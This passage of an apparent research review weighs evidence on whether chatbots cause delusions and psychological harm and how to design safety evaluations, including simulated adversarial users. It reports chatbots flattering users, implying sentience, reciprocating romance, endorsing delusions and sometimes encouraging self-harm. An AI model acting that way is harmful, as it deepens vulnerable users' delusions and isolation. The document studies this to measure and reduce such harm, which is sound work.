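| Had a major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| Had no known risk factor and picked up odd ideas, but was not clearly psychotic | 16 |
| Had no known risk factor and became psychotic | 6 |

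Counting only the last group lowers the rate to about 1 in 100,000 a year, roughly 4% of the usual rate of first psychotic episodes.

The six cases are the most relevant to the produced-vulnerability view but also the least certain. Respondents volunteered what they knew of their friends' histories, and people often hide a psychiatric history from friends. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 20%. Nearly two-thirds of the 60 had a known illness or risk factor, which fits both the trait view and the joint-cause view. The survey can't distinguish between these two views because nobody knows how the same friends would have fared without a chatbot.

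Another survey examined whether vulnerable people choose to use chatbots more. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports on 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 who completed a questionnaire about early signs of psychosis in July 2025. Those with high scores were no more likely than others to have tried a chatbot. Among those who had, however, 22% of the high scorers used one several times a day, compared with 10% of the rest. The high-scoring users were also more likely to turn to a chatbot for emotional support and to call it a friend or therapist.

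These figures give a rough estimate of the effect of self-selection. High scorers made up 47% of the people who used chatbots several times a day and 26% of less frequent users. If chatbots had no effect on anyone and only high scorers ever became psychotic, frequent users would still become psychotic 1.8 times as often as other users. A much larger gap would need further explanation, though the chatbot might not be the cause. For example, people whose illness is just beginning may increase their use far more than a questionnaire about milder symptoms would suggest.

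Buck and Maheux surveyed everyone once, so their results can't show whether the symptoms led to the heavy use or followed from it.

### What the conversations contain

Chat logs record what the chatbot wrote, which surveys and medical notes leave out. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them. Some answered a public appeal, journalists referred others, and others came through the Human Line Project, so a few may also appear in the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analyzed. A language model labeled each of the 391,562 messages using 28 categories, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

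More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21% it implied that it was sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. When users wrote of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged them from it or pointed them to outside help 56% of the time, and encouraged or assisted them about 10% of the time.

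The logs are strong evidence of harmful exchanges, but they can't establish a joint effect of user and chatbot, because Moore and colleagues had no logs from users who stayed well. Chatbots may flatter those users just as often. The researchers also left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so we can't tell from the study how often such flattery isn't followed by delusions.

In the logs, conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages, but the logs do not show which way the influence ran. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more inclined to both romance and long conversations. To find out, researchers would have to change what the chatbot writes.

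### Trials that change the chatbot

Myra Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to different chatbots in experiments published in *Science* in 2026, using models available in 2025. A single conversation with a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. People also trusted the sycophantic model more.

Cheng and colleagues reported that these effects remained after they controlled for characteristics such as age, gender and familiarity with AI. This shows that the average effect was not due to a chance imbalance between the groups, but it doesn't show that everyone was equally affected. If flattery had a large effect on a third of participants and none on the others, the average effect would remain after the same adjustment. The effects still count against a strict trait view, at least for mild harms, because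 people who differed only in which chatbot they got ended up with different attitudes.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) extended the test to three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions of at least seven turns each. Sycophancy made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding over time. If this effect lasts, it would be a mild form of the isolation that the produced-vulnerability view predicts.

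Other trials have found much less. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang and colleagues, followed 981 people for four weeks. The researchers assigned them to text or voice versions of ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, and to different kinds of conversation, then measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. According to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the assigned conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it.

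The trait view can explain both results, since lonely people may choose to talk more. But the trial could not test whether using a chatbot at all made a difference, because every participant used one. It also compared voices and topics rather than flattery and candor. A companion study by Jason Phang and colleagues, which included an analysis of millions of ChatGPT conversations, found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. As with extremist videos on YouTube, an average across all users could easily obscure what happens to this group.

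These trials also tested fairly light use. Fang's participants exchanged about 300 messages each over the four weeks. The 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied averaged more than 20,000, often over only a few months. The trials therefore offer little reassurance about the much heavier use that preceded harm in those cases.

Two further trials found little average effect. In 2025 Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the Kirk study among those that found limited evidence of changes in psychological well-being. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion chatbot or played word games. The chatbot had no overall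 effect on loneliness or relationships. But people who wanted to connect with others tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported a greater influence on their dealings with other people.

That pattern did not appear among the people who played word games, which hints at a joint effect. The evidence is weak because the researchers controlled who used the chatbot but not how human it seemed to each user, and because participants judged its influence on themselves.

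### Taking the chatbot away

Most people who might join a trial already use chatbots, so giving them another may change little. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed existing users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, for about a year. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people seemed to explain the link. But users chose how much to use the app, and only 439 of the 1,182 answered the second survey.

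Zhao and colleagues avoided the first of these problems by paying people to stop using AI assistants. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to stop for either one day or two weeks. Software blocked more than thirty assistants.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). This is a small difference, equivalent to moving a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. The two-week group also reported seeing more people in person, by 0.18 standard deviations, and feeling better supported. Their emotional state and general psychological well-being did not change significantly. Some participants explained that they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to a chatbot.

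This is some of the best evidence that chatbots affect ordinary users, because the participants were not selected for any vulnerability and few of them used AI mainly for companionship. But they knew whether they had given up AI for one day or for two weeks, and people who go without something for two weeks may expect to feel better. As in the feed experiments, a small average effect could also include a large effect on a few people.

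Zhao and colleagues tested two differences between users. The time people spent with AI each day made no difference to the effect on loneliness (p = 0.97), but those who had had a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more (p = 0.02). You would expect this if use slowly displaces other people, as the produced-vulnerability view holds. However, people chose when to join ChatGPT, so early adopters may differ from later ones in many other ways.

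Two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again, the two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.02). After-effects would produce a lasting gap like this. But the two-week group also reported still using AI less, although usage records from some of them did not show a significant difference. Dropout may also have affected the comparison, because about 76% of the two-week group answered the last survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group, and the people who left may have fared differently from those who stayed.

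### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an unusually sycophantic version of GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. The system changed for hundreds of millions of people, while the people themselves stayed much the same. While the update was live, serious harm should have continued at its usual rate if the trait view is right, and risen if either of the other views is.

OpenAI has not published daily figures for the weeks before and after, so nobody outside the company can check this. Reports of harm provide an indirect test. Morrin and colleagues had a date of onset for 86 of their cases, and most fell between April and September 2025. They note that this could reflect the update, but also growing use of chatbots. ChatGPT also gained memory across conversations in the same month as the update. Any of these changes could have increased harm. The support group's website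 form may also have added to the apparent peak, because it opened in August 2025, when people who had become ill that spring or summer were the most likely to be looking for help.

The timing also fits the withdrawn update poorly. The update was live for less than a week, and if cases had been spread evenly over those six months, only about one in 25 would have begun in any given week. A more plausible explanation is that GPT-4o was too agreeable both before and after the update. Bergson and colleagues found that 24 of their 28 cases appeared in notes written after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and 81% of the conversations in Moore's logs were with that model. But these figures are also hard to interpret, because more than half the period Bergson and colleagues searched came after the release, when many more people took up chatbots and many more doctors heard of AI psychosis.

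OpenAI's test before the launch was closer to a controlled experiment, because it compared a small group using the new version with people using the old one. But psychosis is so rare that the group would probably have been too small to reveal an effect, even if the company had looked for one.

Models have changed since then, but there is little evidence about real users of the newer ones. About 12% of the conversations in Moore's logs were with GPT-5, which still produced sycophantic and delusional messages. Moore and colleagues had too few of these conversations to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Bergson and colleagues cite tests with simulated users in which GPT-5.2 Instant, a later OpenAI model, was more likely to challenge delusional ideas, while GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations. If harm depends heavily on the model, findings about people who used GPT-4o could overstate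 the danger of its successors and miss problems that only the successors have.

### The same people may be helped

Many people with mental health problems turn to chatbots because they find them useful. The Danish researchers who found 38 patients with apparent harm also found 32 who seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for example to understand a diagnosis, talk through their problems or feel less alone. Diel and colleagues cite surveys in which between 24% and 49% of users had turned to language models for their mental health, and early reviews that found potential for treatment.

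A randomized trial of a chatbot built for therapy gives firmer evidence. Moore and colleagues report that American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved significantly more with it than people on a waiting list. Some of the improvement may have come from having any treatment at all, since people on the waiting list got none. Even so, all the participants belonged to groups one would call susceptible, and those who used the chatbot got better on average.

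A trial can find no average effect even if the chatbot helps some users and harms others. In the 21-day trial of a companion chatbot, each group would have had about 90 people. If ten of them became much less lonely and ten became lonelier by the same amount, the average would be unchanged. Differential susceptibility makes this quite possible, because the users whom a bad chatbot harms most may also gain most from a good one. None of the trials described here randomly assigned people with a known history of psychosis or mania to a careful or a flattering chatbot, so they can't show whether the people most harmed by a flattering chatbot would also gain most from a careful one.

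The table compares the main studies. "Balanced" means that random assignment made the groups of users alike on average.

| Study | What was held fixed | What varied | View it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierre and colleagues, one patient's two episodes | The patient | Model, medication and sleep | Joint-cause; the relapse leans toward trait |
| Danish records, Aarhus University | Nothing; all were psychiatric patients | Nothing by design | None |
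| Bergson and colleagues, Vanderbilt records | A diagnosis of psychosis | Kind of contact with AI | Joint-cause, with early illness as the susceptibility |
| Morrin and colleagues, reports of harm | Nothing; all reported harm | Nothing by design | None |
| Astral Codex Ten, reader survey | Nothing | Friends' known histories | Trait or joint-cause for most cases |
| Buck and Maheux, survey of young adults | Age range and country | Signs of psychosis risk | Trait, weakly, through self-selection |
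| Moore and colleagues, chat logs | Nothing; all reported harm | Messages within each log | None; harmful exchanges, but no comparison users |
| Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy experiments | Users, balanced | Sycophancy | Against a strict trait view, for mild harms |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Users, balanced | Sycophantic, challenging, neutral or no chatbot | Produced-vulnerability, for mild harms |
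| Fang and colleagues, four-week trial | Users, balanced | Voice or text, and topic | Trait, weakly |
| Companion chatbot or word games, 21 days | Users, balanced | Having a companion chatbot | Joint-cause, weakly |
| Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI | Users, balanced | Access to AI | Produced-vulnerability, for loneliness |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Nearly the same users | Model, memory and publicity | None without OpenAI's daily figures |

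## How each view designs a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation tests how an AI system behaves in situations where it could do harm. Trials with real people are slow and can ethically risk only mild harms, so most evaluations of chatbots use simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a person with a given profile. The three views lead evaluators to different choices about which users to include, how many chatbots to test and how long the conversations should last.

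### What to vary and what to measure

On the trait view, an evaluator would keep the chatbot the same and vary the users. For example, 1,000 people with a history of mania and 1,000 without could use it for a year. If one group were harmed more, the company would know whom to warn. But because the study would include only one chatbot, it couldn't show whether another would have harmed fewer people in either group.

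Some evaluations cover only one group of users. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians wrote scenarios about adolescents, and a language model played the teenagers, adapting its messages to the chatbot's replies. Variants of each scenario show which kinds of teenage behavior lead to poor replies. A test like this can't show whether teenagers fare worse than adults, because it includes no adults.

On the joint-cause view, an evaluator should test every kind of user with every chatbot, which is called a crossed design, and check whether changing the chatbot matters more for some users than for others. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) applies this design to one feature of the user, the presence of delusions. Its 30 simulated people go through three patterns of distress in 16-turn conversations, with and without delusions, so an evaluator can separate a chatbot's response to delusions from its response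 to distress. A crossed design misses any susceptibility that the evaluator didn't think to include. It also treats users' profiles as fixed, so it can't detect a user who becomes susceptible during the test.

To test the produced-vulnerability view, researchers would start with healthy users, measure their susceptibility and follow them for months. They would need a comparison group that uses a different chatbot or none, because some people would get worse anyway. This design leaves out people who are already ill, who may be in the most immediate danger. The study would also take so long that the company may have replaced the chatbot before the results arrive.

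| | Trait view | Joint-cause view | Produced-vulnerability view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary | Users | Users and chatbots, in every combination | Chatbots, over a long period |
| Keep the same | The chatbot | The length and setting of the conversations | Users' good health at the start |
| Measure | Which groups come to harm | Whether the choice of chatbot matters more for some users | Whether users become easier to harm |
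| Cannot see | Harm that another chatbot would have prevented | Users who become susceptible during use | Harm to people who were already ill |

### A test that crosses users with chatbots

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran a test called SIM-VAIL. They paired each of five psychological vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with each of six user intents: to have a belief confirmed, to get permission for something risky, to be reassured, to depend on the chatbot emotionally, to play down symptoms and to glorify an extreme state. One of the 30 resulting profiles was a person with paranoid psychosis who trusts almost no one except the chatbot.

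Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, played each user profile in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. It was instructed to stay in character and plan messages likely to bring out a failure. Each conversation ended when Sonnet judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, then scored how concerning the chatbot's behavior had been, from 1 to 10.

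Chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Replies to users with obsessive-compulsive disorder were much more concerning, though, when they sought dependence or help with a risky plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score of the nine chatbots, 1.02, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 at 3.02, and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. All nine models now have successors, so the ranking is weak evidence of which current chatbot is safest.

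The scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis. The stopping rule could have partly caused this, since a conversation that stops at a failure always ends badly. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore continued the conversations that had stopped early to the full ten turns. The average score for whole conversations rose by only about 5%, and most conversations kept the same general pattern.

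The researchers also changed single messages in about 500 of the conversations. When they replaced the chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue, the chatbot's next five replies improved slightly, scoring 0.41 points lower on average. The simulated user had the same profile and instructions in both versions, so the chatbot's own words had helped keep the conversation dangerous. Softening the user's message just before the concerning reply also made that reply safer.

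As a control, psychologically healthy simulated users approached the same chatbots with the same six intents, and the chatbots' scores were significantly lower. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the risks were specific to vulnerable users, as the joint-cause view predicts. But some of this difference follows from the scoring rules, under which reassurance or validation is concerning only when it reinforces a problem, for instance by endorsing a distorted belief. A chatbot that reassured everyone in the same words would get a worse score with the vulnerable users. The controls therefore can't show whether the chatbots treated healthy users differently.

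### Dividing the variation in SIM-VAIL

The published statistics can be used to estimate how much of the variation in scores is associated with the user and how much with the chatbot. An F-value is the variation associated with a factor, per degree of freedom, divided by the variation between repeats of the same test. Multiplying each F-value by the factor's degrees of freedom therefore expresses every factor's variation in the same unit.

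| Source of variation | F-value | Degrees of freedom | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 105.72 | 4 | 423 | 21.5% |
| Intent | 26.68 | 5 | 133 | 6.8% |
| Vulnerability and intent jointly | 17.42 | 20 | 348 | 17.7% |
| Chatbot | 102.4 | 8 | 819 | 41.7% |
| Vulnerability and chatbot jointly | 4.65 | 32 | 149 | 7.6% |
| Intent and chatbot jointly | 2.31 | 40 | 92 | 4.7% |

The first three rows describe the user's profile and total 46%. The chatbot accounts for 42%, and the joint effects of profile and chatbot for 12%.

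The table leaves out the three-way effect, which is how far a chatbot's score depends on the particular pairing of vulnerability and intent. Its F-value is 1.6, but it has 160 degrees of freedom, so the product of the two is 256. Including it changes the shares to 41% for the profile, 37% for the chatbot and 22% for their joint effects. Much of the increase in the joint share is noise, because a factor with no effect would still have an F-value of about 1. Subtracting 1 from every F-value before multiplying by the degrees of freedom gives about 45%, 42% and 14%, close to the original shares.

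The 46% supports the trait view less than it may appear to, because less than half of it is associated with vulnerability alone. The rest involves intent, which can change from one evening to the next and so is closer to a state than a trait.

The shares also depend on which chatbots and profiles the researchers chose to test. If they had tested only Claude Sonnet 4.5, they would have found hardly any difference between users, because its average was almost at the bottom of the scale. With nine equally careful chatbots, the chatbot's share would have been close to zero. Adding the healthy controls to the 30 profiles would probably have raised the profile's share. Lewontin's objection that shares of variation are not shares of causation applies here too.

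SIM-VAIL's scores measure what chatbots wrote, not whether anyone fell ill or recovered. A reply that scores 9 might have no effect on one real person and seriously harm another.

### Scripted users based on real cases

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had allegedly contributed to severe harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They created five versions of each case for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, giving 2,160 scenarios. GPT-5 wrote the user's messages in advance, following clinical models of how each condition gets worse. Four models then replied to these messages, and GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply made the situation better or worse.

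Overall, 53% of the replies improved the situation and 37% made it worse. On average, GPT-5's replies were helpful 87% of the time, compared with 26% for Euryale, a model people often use for role-play. GPT-5 may have had an advantage because it wrote the users' messages and a smaller model from the same family judged the replies.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that age, gender and income explained 3.1% of the outcomes, while "system-level" factors explained 96.1%. They counted the type of harm and the stage of the crisis as system-level factors, along with the choice of model. But whether a user is psychotic, and how badly, is a fact about the user. Their result looks like the opposite of SIM-VAIL's mostly because the two studies classify this kind of information differently.

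The fixed script is a more serious limitation. A user in this test gets worse on schedule, even if the chatbot has just given excellent advice. The chatbot can respond badly, but it can't help or harm the user, so the test excludes the influence that the produced-vulnerability view is about.

### Replaying the conversations of people who were harmed

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built *DelusionEval* from real conversations rather than invented users. They took 589 excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, from the logs of 18 people in Moore's earlier study of delusional conversations. They gave a newer model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and recorded its reply. When they moved on to the next message, they left that reply out and used the original log. A judge model checked the replies for 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

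*DelusionEval* avoids part of the difficulty of replaying a conversation to a different chatbot. Each user message still makes sense because it follows the reply the user actually received. However, the replay can't show how the user would have responded to the new chatbot. A chatbot that gently questioned an idea on the first day might have prevented everything that followed, but the replay would count that as only one good reply.

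All the models showed fewer delusional behaviors than the chatbots in the original logs. These behaviors appeared in 86% of the relevant replies in the logs, compared with 50% for GPT-4o and 16% for GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model. The drop from 86% to 50% is not evidence of progress, because GPT-4o had written most of the original replies. Moore and colleagues picked these passages for their harmful behavior, so a second attempt by the same model would usually look better. The original chatbots may also have had memory and hidden instructions that the replay lacked.

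The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 is much better evidence that the system matters, because both models answered the same messages from the same people. But newer models were not always safer. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Grok 4.20 showed delusional behaviors in 70% of its replies.

*DelusionEval* has no healthy comparison group, so it can show that one chatbot is safer than another for people like the 18 it covers, but not whether harm depends on the combination of user and chatbot.

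### One message or many

Many older tests give a chatbot one message and score the reply. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but the same message can mean different things in different conversations. In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) gave three chatbots a short conversation that ends with a question about which luxury item would look impressive. On its own, this is a shopping question, but the user had first described a day so hard that it felt like dying, then complained about being treated as past their prime at thirty. Claude 4.6 never went along with the purchase in 100 sessions, while Grok 4.1 did in 98.

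A longer conversation can also change how the chatbot behaves. In *DelusionEval*, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. A company that tested only the shorter version would have underestimated the danger to its heaviest users.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that chatbots did better in later stages, with helpful replies making up 52% of non-neutral replies in the first stage and 65% in the fourth. In SIM-VAIL, risk rose with every turn. The simulated users probably explain the difference. Archiwaranguprok's scripted users describe increasingly obvious symptoms, which are easier for a chatbot to recognize, while SIM-VAIL's users keep looking for a weakness in the chatbot and may not ask directly for help with self-harm. An evaluation therefore needs to include both subtle early signs and open crises,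 and to distinguish the length of a conversation from the severity of what the user describes.

It is hard to say how long a test conversation needs to be. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) uses 20 turns because most simulated conversations in pilot tests had settled into a pattern by about the 15th. Conversations with real people may not settle that early, since the people in Moore's logs exchanged thousands of messages on average.

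### How far to trust simulated users and judges

An evaluation with simulated users is only as good as the model that plays the user and the model that scores the replies.

To check the scoring in SIM-VAIL, 27 doctors rated 375 exchanges without seeing the automated scores. The correlation between a doctor and the automated judge was 0.49, and the correlation between two doctors was 0.41, where 1 means perfect agreement. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge was at least as reliable as another clinician. That is fair, but matching another clinician is a low standard. If the doctors' disagreements were random, even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only about 0.64 with any one doctor (the square root of 0.41). Under the same assumption, the automated judge's correlation with the average of many doctors would be about 0.77.

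That would be quite good for comparing chatbots, although averaging does not remove mistakes that all the doctors share. Probably few of the doctors were psychiatrists, since none of the ten who gave a specialty was one. A psychiatrist on the research team, who rated whole conversations, agreed with the judge more closely.

The doctors also found 80% of the simulated users' messages plausible or genuine. But the strategy behind those messages was unrealistic, because the simulated users in SIM-VAIL were trying to make the chatbot fail, which few real people do. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes the failure rate a poor estimate of how often real conversations go wrong.

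Ordinary simulated users can be unrealistic in the opposite direction. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on practical tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, too similar in style and rarely frustrated, which made the AI systems appear more successful than they were with people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), however, simulated users made AI systems look worse than they were on the hardest tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. A simulated user with delusions could likewise give up a false belief too easily, or cling to it because its instructions say to.

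The choice of model to play the user can change an evaluation's conclusion. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated users one characteristic at a time and measured how often their messages treated the chatbot as having a mind, for example by confiding in it or asking what it thought. Attachment anxiety, a fear of being abandoned, raised the share of such messages by 24.0 percentage points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user, but by only 1.6 when GPT-6.1 Sol did. An evaluator using only one of these models would report that anxious people are at special risk if it was Claude Haiku 5.5, but not if it was GPT-6.1 Sol.

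Yan and colleagues also note that simulated users follow the profile they are given, so the profile tends to have a strong effect. They cite a parallel study of simulated users and real people in which the AI's characteristics mattered much more with the real people. If this is generally true, simulations exaggerate the role of user traits, which the trait view emphasizes, and understate the role of the system. The profile's 46% share in SIM-VAIL may be too high for this reason as well.

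More elaborate simulators may reduce some of these problems. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) represents each simulated user as a network of thoughts, feelings, behaviors and events that affect one another. For example, anxiety might lead a user to avoid talking about personal struggles, which deepens the isolation and the anxiety. Some links start hidden and become active when the conversation touches on them. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees rated these simulated users more authentic, on average, than those from earlier simulators.

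This comes closer to a person who changes, but the complete network exists before the first message, so the conversation can only bring out hidden susceptibilities that are already in it. A simulator could include a rule for creating new susceptibilities, but the rule would assume the effect being tested.

### Why joint effects need large samples

Testing with real people avoids these problems, but a trial large enough to detect an average effect may be far too small to detect an interaction effect. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why.

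Suppose that half the people in a trial get a flattering chatbot and half a careful one, and that half of each group is susceptible. To estimate the average effect, researchers compare two halves of the sample. To estimate the joint effect, they work out the chatbot's effect separately in susceptible and robust people and subtract one from the other, so they are comparing four quarters. If *N* is the number of people and σ the standard deviation of the outcome, the standard errors are:

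average effect: 2σ/√*N*

joint effect: 4σ/√*N*

The joint effect is thus twice as uncertain, and it is often smaller as well. If the flattering chatbot adds 25 points of harm in susceptible people and 15 in robust ones, the average effect is 20 and the joint effect is 10. The joint effect is then half as large with twice the uncertainty, so its ratio to its uncertainty is a quarter of the average effect's. Since uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the researchers need 4², or 16, times as many people to detect the joint effect as reliably.

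A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting this joint effect. If it did detect the effect, its estimate would on average be more than three times too large. Most chatbot trials so far were designed to detect average effects, so their failure to find differences in risk between users is very weak evidence that everyone is equally at risk.

Researchers need 16 times as many people to measure the joint effect as to measure the average effect if the joint effect is half as large. If the chatbot adds 30 points in one group and 10 in the other, they need four times as many. If it adds 40 points in susceptible people and none in robust ones, they need no more people than for the average effect. The strict form of the joint-cause view, in which harm requires a predisposition, is therefore the easiest version to test.

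Other sources give different multiples because they start from a different study. The statistics blog Data Colada starts with a trial in one group where the effect is at full strength. If that trial needed 100 people and the effect is 70% weaker in a second group, detecting the difference would take 800 people. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes 12 shapes of joint effect for the same reason.

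These figures are for a sample in which half the people are susceptible. If only 5% were, as might happen in a trial open to everyone, the researchers would need 5.3 times as many people for the same precision. Recruiting equal numbers of susceptible and non-susceptible people avoids the need for this larger sample.

To learn about users in general, an evaluator needs more profiles than SIM-VAIL's 30, and several models to play them. Simulated conversations are cheap, but running the same 30 profiles a thousand times each would only make the results for those profiles more precise.

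### One evaluation for all three views

A single evaluation could distinguish the three views if it measured users' susceptibility before and after they used a chatbot, and varied the chatbot. The harm studied would have to be mild, such as unjustified confidence in one's own idea, a much weaker form of what happened to the man who thought he had discovered a new formula.

The researchers would run a flattering chatbot and a careful one through simulated conversations, with at least three models playing the user. They would also replay real logs to make sure that even the flattering chatbot responded safely to suicidal thoughts.

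The researchers would then recruit adults who are working on a personal project, such as a business plan or a theory, and exclude anyone with a history of psychosis or mania or with current suicidal thoughts. Each participant would invent a simple product and spend ten minutes discussing it with a chatbot that praises it. The rise in the participant's confidence would directly measure susceptibility to flattery. The researchers would select 1,500 people with a small rise and 1,500 with a large one.

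For the next eight weeks, a third of each group, chosen at random, would discuss their projects with the flattering chatbot and a third with the careful one. The rest would use a search engine as a comparison, in case both chatbots do harm. A panel that did not know which tool each participant had used would rate every project. The harm score would be the participant's rating of their own project, out of 100, minus the panel's.

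Finally, everyone would use the careful chatbot for four weeks and then repeat the ten-minute test with a new product. The three views predict different results, illustrated here with invented numbers. Each number is how many more points of overconfidence the flattering chatbot causes than the careful one.

| | People with low susceptibility at the start | People with high susceptibility at the start | Repeat of the ten-minute test |
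|---|---|---|---|
| Trait view | 0 | 0 | No difference between the groups |
| Joint-cause view | 0 | 10 | No difference between the groups |
| Produced-vulnerability view | 5 | 5 | Praise has a larger effect on people who had the flattering chatbot, even if they started low |

If the trait view is right, susceptible people would be more overconfident whichever chatbot they had used. The result could also be mixed, with the flattering chatbot having a lasting effect only on people who were already susceptible. That would mean the chatbot had worsened an existing susceptibility.

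The comparison in the last column has to be between the randomly assigned groups, because a before-and-after comparison would be misleading. People with an unusually high score on the first test tend to score lower on the second, whatever they did in between. Eight weeks of flattery might make people tired of praise, so that the flattering chatbot's users respond less to it on the second test. That would count against the produced-vulnerability view, at least for this kind of harm.

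If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 2.5 points, or a joint effect of 5 points, among the 2,000 people with a chatbot. That is enough to detect the pattern the joint-cause view predicts in the table. If the flattering chatbot instead added 6.25 points in susceptible people and 3.75 in the others, the joint effect would be only 2.5 points, and the researchers would need about 8,000 people to detect it. The repeated test could detect a difference of about 3.5 points among the 1,000 chatbot users who started with low susceptibility. The researchers would need to recruit extra people to allow for dropout.

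This trial would not test for psychosis or suicidal thinking because it is limited to mild harms, but it could show how far to trust simulations. Before looking at the results, the researchers could create a simulated version of each participant from the answers given at the start and run it through the same eight weeks. Comparing the simulated participants with the real ones would then show whether the simulations respond too strongly to their profiles and too weakly to the chatbot, as Yan and colleagues suspect, and by how much.

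## Where responsibility is placed

Companies have had to act before any such trial. They decide who may use a chatbot, when to interrupt a conversation and how the model should answer, and each decision depends on an assumption about where harm comes from. Legislators, judges and jurors have to make similar assumptions.

### What companies do

Terms of use treat the user as the source of risk. OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13, in addition to the rules on parental consent and self-harm that came up in the Raine case. Such rules protect few people, since someone who is suicidal is unlikely to stop because of a contract. They matter more after harm has occurred, when the company can argue that the user broke them.

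Age limits also treat the user as the source of risk, but a company can apply them before anyone comes to harm. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended conversations with its characters to under-18s in November 2025. In January 2026, OpenAI began using people's activity on ChatGPT to estimate whether they were minors, so it could give minors a more restricted version. These rules restrict 17-year-olds even if they are healthy, and they don't protect vulnerable adults, such as a 25-year-old in the first week of mania.

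Crisis detection looks for risk at particular moments in a conversation. OpenAI uses it to offer hotline numbers and safer models. Since September 2025, the company has also used it to alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's. Most of these measures can help a user of any age or history. They suit suicidal messages better than delusions, because a delusion may grow for weeks before any single message looks like an emergency.

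A developer that changes the model is treating the system as the source of risk. OpenAI did this when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and again when it updated GPT-5 to respond better to distress. Nobody has to identify the susceptible users first, which is a large advantage when many of them have no diagnosis. But everyone gets the changed model, including people the old one helped.

A company can use all these measures together, as OpenAI does. Adding a clause to the terms of use costs almost nothing, but making a chatbot less agreeable may drive away users, since the people who tried the sycophantic update before its launch liked it.

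### Protecting groups or protecting situations

The bioethicist Florencia Luna argued in 2009 that ethics committees should stop labeling whole populations as vulnerable. She proposed "layers, not labels," in which vulnerability is made up of layers that a person can gain and lose. A widower might have one layer because he is grieving and another because he lives alone, and he would lose the second if his sister moved in.

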